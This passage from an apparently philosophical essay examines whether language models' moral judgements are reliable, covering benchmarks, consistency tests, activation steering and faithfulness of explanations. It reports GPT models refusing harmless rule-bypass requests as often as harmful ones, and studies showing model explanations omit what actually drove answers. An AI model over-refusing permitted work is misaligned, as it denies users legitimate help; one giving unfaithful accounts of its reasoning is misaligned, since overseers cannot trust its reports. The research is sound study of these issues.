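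Even if style had no effect on the ratings, they would measure what people think of the advice, not whether it is right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said it is wrongheaded to assume that crowd workers who read a dilemma quickly are more reliable than Appiah, who thought about it at length.

### Newer models and philosophers' checklists

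A more demanding test uses experts' criteria instead of the public's ratings. For the 2025 benchmark MoReBench, philosophers wrote checklists for a large set of dilemmas, each listing 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. The best models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 percent of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays. They asked models to write checklists too, and measured how much of each philosopher's list the model's list covered.

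| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in the model's checklist | Score for the model's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

In a sample of 100 dilemmas, points found only in the models' checklists also outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar then found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After they had these criteria rewritten, the essays' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

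After these results, it is hard to claim that models overlook most of what matters in a dilemma. The results are less useful for comparing models, since the small LLaMA 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing checklists. Some of the rise after the criteria were rewritten is unsurprising, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. GPT-5.4, one of the models being tested, proposed the new wording, although a second model reviewed it.

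For a reliabilist, the main limitation of Zhu and Lazar's method is that someone could list every consideration for and against, say, reporting a friend to the police and still reach the wrong conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes another test, which comes closer to measuring verdicts. Models received requests from users who wanted help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would have harmed nobody. In control cases, a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while Grok often helped even when the request was obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart.

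A model that refuses every request correctly refuses all the harmful ones, just as a machine that flags every act as wrong catches every wrong act. But a refusal may not express a moral belief. Lazar suspects that the GPT models refuse so often because OpenAI trains them to defer to authority. If so, the test measures obedience as much as moral judgement.

### What would measure moral accuracy?

Most tests compare models with people. According to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), human responses have been the gold standard, but online survey respondents now sometimes submit AI-written answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also criticise the focus on whether models can match human judgements.

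Agreement between models and people is harder to measure than it seems, because correlation ignores some kinds of disagreement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who had rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. If, for example, people rate three acts at −2, 0 and 2, where negative numbers mean bad, and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is perfect, even though the model rates the bad act as worse and the good act as better than people do.

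Perfect agreement would not establish accuracy either. If engineers trained a model on what people in Raquel's society write and tested it against what those people believe, it could score 100 percent while approving of strangers who squeeze women on nights out. Its agreement with them would not be independent evidence that they are right, because the same mistaken beliefs would have shaped both the model and the test.

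Using an expert as the standard leaves open the question of which expert to use. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's answers to a series of cases. At best, the program could predict what that ethicist would say about a new case. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about both cases and principles.

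To test a model, a reliabilist would need cases whose correct verdicts we know without relying on the opinions that shaped the model. The cases would also have to resemble those on which people will use it. We have something like this for easy cases, since hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. But a perfect score on easy cases is weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones. Lazar's group assumes that people in a liberal democracy can reasonably disagree about deep moral questions, so it tests whether a model's answer is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, which avoids the need for known verdicts. That may be a sensible standard for a product whose users hold many moral views, but it doesn't measure the proportion of true verdicts, which a reliabilist needs.

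Researchers can sometimes show that a model is unreliable without knowing the moral truth. Zhu and Lazar cite a finding by Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Suppose a model judges 100 acts right or wrong, first from a plain description and then with an irrelevant sad story added, and 30 of its verdicts change. One verdict in each of those 30 pairs must be false, so at most 170 of the 200 verdicts are true, and the model is no more than 85 percent accurate on this set.

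This method only sets an upper limit, since a model that approved of everything would never contradict itself, but it can expose biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people do and had a yes–no bias that people lack. If a model answers "no" when asked whether an act is permissible and "no" when asked whether it is wrong, one of the answers is false, whatever the truth about the act.

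### A right answer from the wrong process

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Julia Haas and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model whose answers are usually right might be imitating moral reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains Haas and colleagues' "facsimile problem" as the lack of any guarantee that the process behind a model's answer has the same structure as the reasoning in the answer.

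The problem is especially serious because models' enormous training sets often include published moral dilemmas and discussions of them. A model that gives the standard answer to a famous dilemma may be reproducing what philosophers have written about it. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that tests of verdicts alone can't distinguish valid reasoning from pattern matching.

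A reliabilist can accept that a student who remembers what a good teacher said about lying can have a justified belief about it. But memorised answers can make a process look more reliable in a test than it will be in use. Suppose 80 of the 100 dilemmas in a test also appear in a model's training text, and the model is right about 95 percent of those but only 60 percent of the others. It then gets 88 right. If only 20 of every 100 dilemmas that users bring appear in the training text, the model will get about 67 of every 100 right.

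Haas and colleagues therefore recommend questions that a model is unlikely to have met. One example, from UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Haas and colleagues also recommend changing one detail of a case at a time. A competent judge's verdict should change with a detail that usually matters morally, such as whether someone lies to their spouse to hide an affair or to keep a birthday party secret. It should stay the same if the detail usually doesn't matter, such as whether they lie on a Monday or a Tuesday.

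If we adapted the learned emotional competence view to machines, we would need a test that could expose a machine that detects angry writing instead of wrongdoing. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of such a test in *Discerning What Matters*. They assessed whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them with reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when information was missing. Lazar, who worked on the study, reports that models did at least as well as people on plain descriptions, but tended to do worse relative to people when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

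That test had only twelve cases. Lazar describes a later one with 1,000, in which irrelevant details and chat transcripts hardly affected which moral features the models identified. Together with the shifts that Shaw and colleagues found, this suggests that an irrelevant sad story may change how a model weighs the facts but not which ones it identifies. However, both tests use short written descriptions, and Lazar points out that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters.

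### Does the model have a settled view?

Haas and colleagues also describe models as brittle. In one case, researchers got opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they asked the model to choose from a list or write a short reply. Only beliefs can be justified, and if a model condemns an act in one format and approves of it in the other, it is unclear which verdict, if either, it believes.

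Lazar and colleagues tested a related kind of stability. They wrote seven versions of each of a set of statements, each version clearly better than the last. For example, the versions might describe rescues that save more and more people. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose the better versions more often.

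The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, while a model not yet trained as an assistant scored 10 percent. Yet when the researchers asked models to compare the versions directly, their answers matched the expected order about 97 percent of the time. So a model could rank saving ten people above saving five, but choose saving five over some third option more often than it chose saving ten over that same option.

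People are inconsistent too, and we still credit them with moral beliefs. We also don't expect a belief to stay the same under every change of wording. It therefore seems reasonable to say that a model has a belief about a kind of case when its verdicts on such cases are stable, but not when they depend on the format of the question.

### Moral concepts inside a model

Because a facsimile can give the right answers, some researchers look inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies 14 models from four families using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

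When a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find how a model represents care, for example, the researchers gave it short scenarios in which someone violates care and others in which someone violates a different moral foundation or a social convention. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, which they could use to score the activations for new text.

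They tried these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven models that had not yet had assistant training, each of the five directions separated posts about its own concern from posts about mere social norms. Models therefore acquire this structure by learning to predict text, and assistant training only modifies it. The separation was often modest. On a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the researchers report only that every result was above 0.55. A score of 0.55 would mean that, for example, a post about care scores higher than a post about social norms only 55 times in 100.

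Yu and colleagues also added the direction for a moral concern to a model's activations, which shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire towards that concern. Subtracting the direction shifted the answers away from it. The shifts were regular for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, so the directions influence the models' answers rather than merely correlating with them.

These findings count against the idea that models only match surface wording. They also bear on Semler's suggestion that a system with the concept of wrongness should be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones, since the directions separate the two to some extent. But representing a moral concern does not guarantee a correct moral judgement. A model could recognise that a post is about loyalty and be wrong about whether the person in it was disloyal. The researchers checked the directions against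 human labels, which show how people classify posts but not what is right or wrong.

The interventions show that changing the representation of care can change an answer, but they leave open whether a model relies on that representation appropriately when nobody interferes, which is the question that interests Haas and colleagues. To test this, researchers could change a morally relevant detail in a story, check whether the representation changes too, and then block the change in the representation to see whether the verdict stays the same as for the original story. If it does, this would be evidence that the model had reached its verdict through the consideration in question, as competence-based theories of justification require.

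### Do stated reasons produce the verdict?

Access internalists require a justified belief to have a ground that the believer can become aware of, and a model's explanation looks like a report of one. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations fit their choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. They used three styles of prompt and collected more than 600 responses.

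Another language model then sorted the responses by the stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed. At the lowest stages people reason from punishment and self-interest, in the middle from social expectations and rules, and at the highest from abstract principles such as human rights. Of the models' responses, 86 percent were at the two highest stages, compared with about 20 percent for people. Only 10 percent of the models' responses were at Stage 4, which concerns law and order and accounts for about half of people's reasoning.

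Stated reasons matched choices fairly well overall, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In some models, however, the researchers found what they call moral decoupling, where a model cites high principles but makes a choice that fits a lower stage. For example, a model might write that a life is worth more than any property and then advise Heinz not to break the law. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length.

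Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned "moral ventriloquism", the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. Their evidence for this is mixed. Models' reasoning stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, which they take to show that the models ignore the differences between problems. But a philosopher who discussed every dilemma in terms of rights would also stay at one stage, while saying different things about each. The measure of decoupling is also questionable, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. Someone may advise Heinz not to steal because he could go to prison, or because a fair legal system deserves respect, and these reasons belong to different stages. The researchers accept that behaviour alone can't establish what happens inside a model.

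A match between reasons and choices also doesn't show that the reasons produced the choices. The biased interviewer could cite a candidate's nervous glance, vote against her, and be consistent, even though the bias decided the vote. Kasat and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models' step-by-step explanations left out what had influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

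When this happens, the model has at most propositional justification, since its verdict doesn't rest on the grounds it gives. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the assumption that an imitation of reasoning would fail when someone questions a particular inference. This is a good test of whether a model can defend a view, but weaker evidence about what led to the verdict, because a clever advocate can defend every step of an argument made up afterwards.

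Interventions like those of Yu and colleagues could provide a more direct test, because the researchers would know what caused the change in judgement. Suppose they strengthen the direction for authority, the model switches from excusing an employee's disobedience to condemning it, and they prompt it to explain why. If its explanations reliably mention an unusual concern with authority when they have strengthened that direction, but not otherwise, the model has some access to its own states. If the explanation is the same either way, it is only a plausible account of why someone might condemn disobedience.

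A model that failed this test would be more like the hunch machine than the explainer, even if its explanations were eloquent. An access internalist might still count it as justified if it could check its verdict against reasons afterwards and withdraw the verdict when they didn't support it. The verdict would then be based on the check, even if something else had first suggested it. Mentalists don't require access, and could treat the model's internal representations as grounds if those representations are mental states.

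### A state that works like an emotion

Lazar asks what it would mean for sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement depends on emotion, if models' moral judgements turned out to depend on circuits that function like emotions. Such a circuit would give a model a functional emotional state, like the unfeeling machine's version of indignation, but the model would not necessarily feel the emotion.

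None of the evidence so far establishes even the functional state. The directions that Yu and colleagues found represent moral concerns, and a person can think about cruelty without being angry. If a sad story changes a model's verdict, that doesn't show that the model is sad, since emotional words could affect the output in other ways. Models also need to represent characters' emotions to predict what an angry or frightened character will say next. To find a functional state, researchers would have to identify a representation of indignation that is active when nobody in the text is indignant, and show that suppressing it changes the model's verdicts.

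A process reliabilist would care about this result if the state affected accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 acts in normal use, but only 75 when researchers suppress the state. The state is then part of a more reliable process, whether or not the model feels anything. But if researchers had to switch the state on by hand at the right moments, the model would resemble Tim, whose emotions are accurate because a demon keeps them that way. The state would tend to make the model less reliable if an irrelevant sad story could trigger it.

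Access internalists would ask whether the model can detect the state and take it into account. If it detected that a sad story had influenced its verdict, it could take this as a reason to reconsider, as Amina does when her indignation embarrasses her. This doesn't require feeling, unless the internalist thinks access itself has to be felt.

Emotional dogmatists, and emotional reliabilists who follow Harrison's definition, would treat only a felt emotion as relevant. Finding a functional state would not show that the model feels anything.

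Asking a model whether it has feelings would not settle the question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in human-like language without enough evidence, much as people see faces in clouds. Models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings, so a model that has none could still write that a cruel act makes it uneasy. The facsimile problem therefore applies to reports of feeling as well as to moral reasoning.

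If language models without feelings became reliable moral judges, they would be a counterexample to the claim that every sound moral judgement requires the judge to feel an emotion. They would not refute the weaker claim that the people whose writing they learned from needed emotions to make such judgements.
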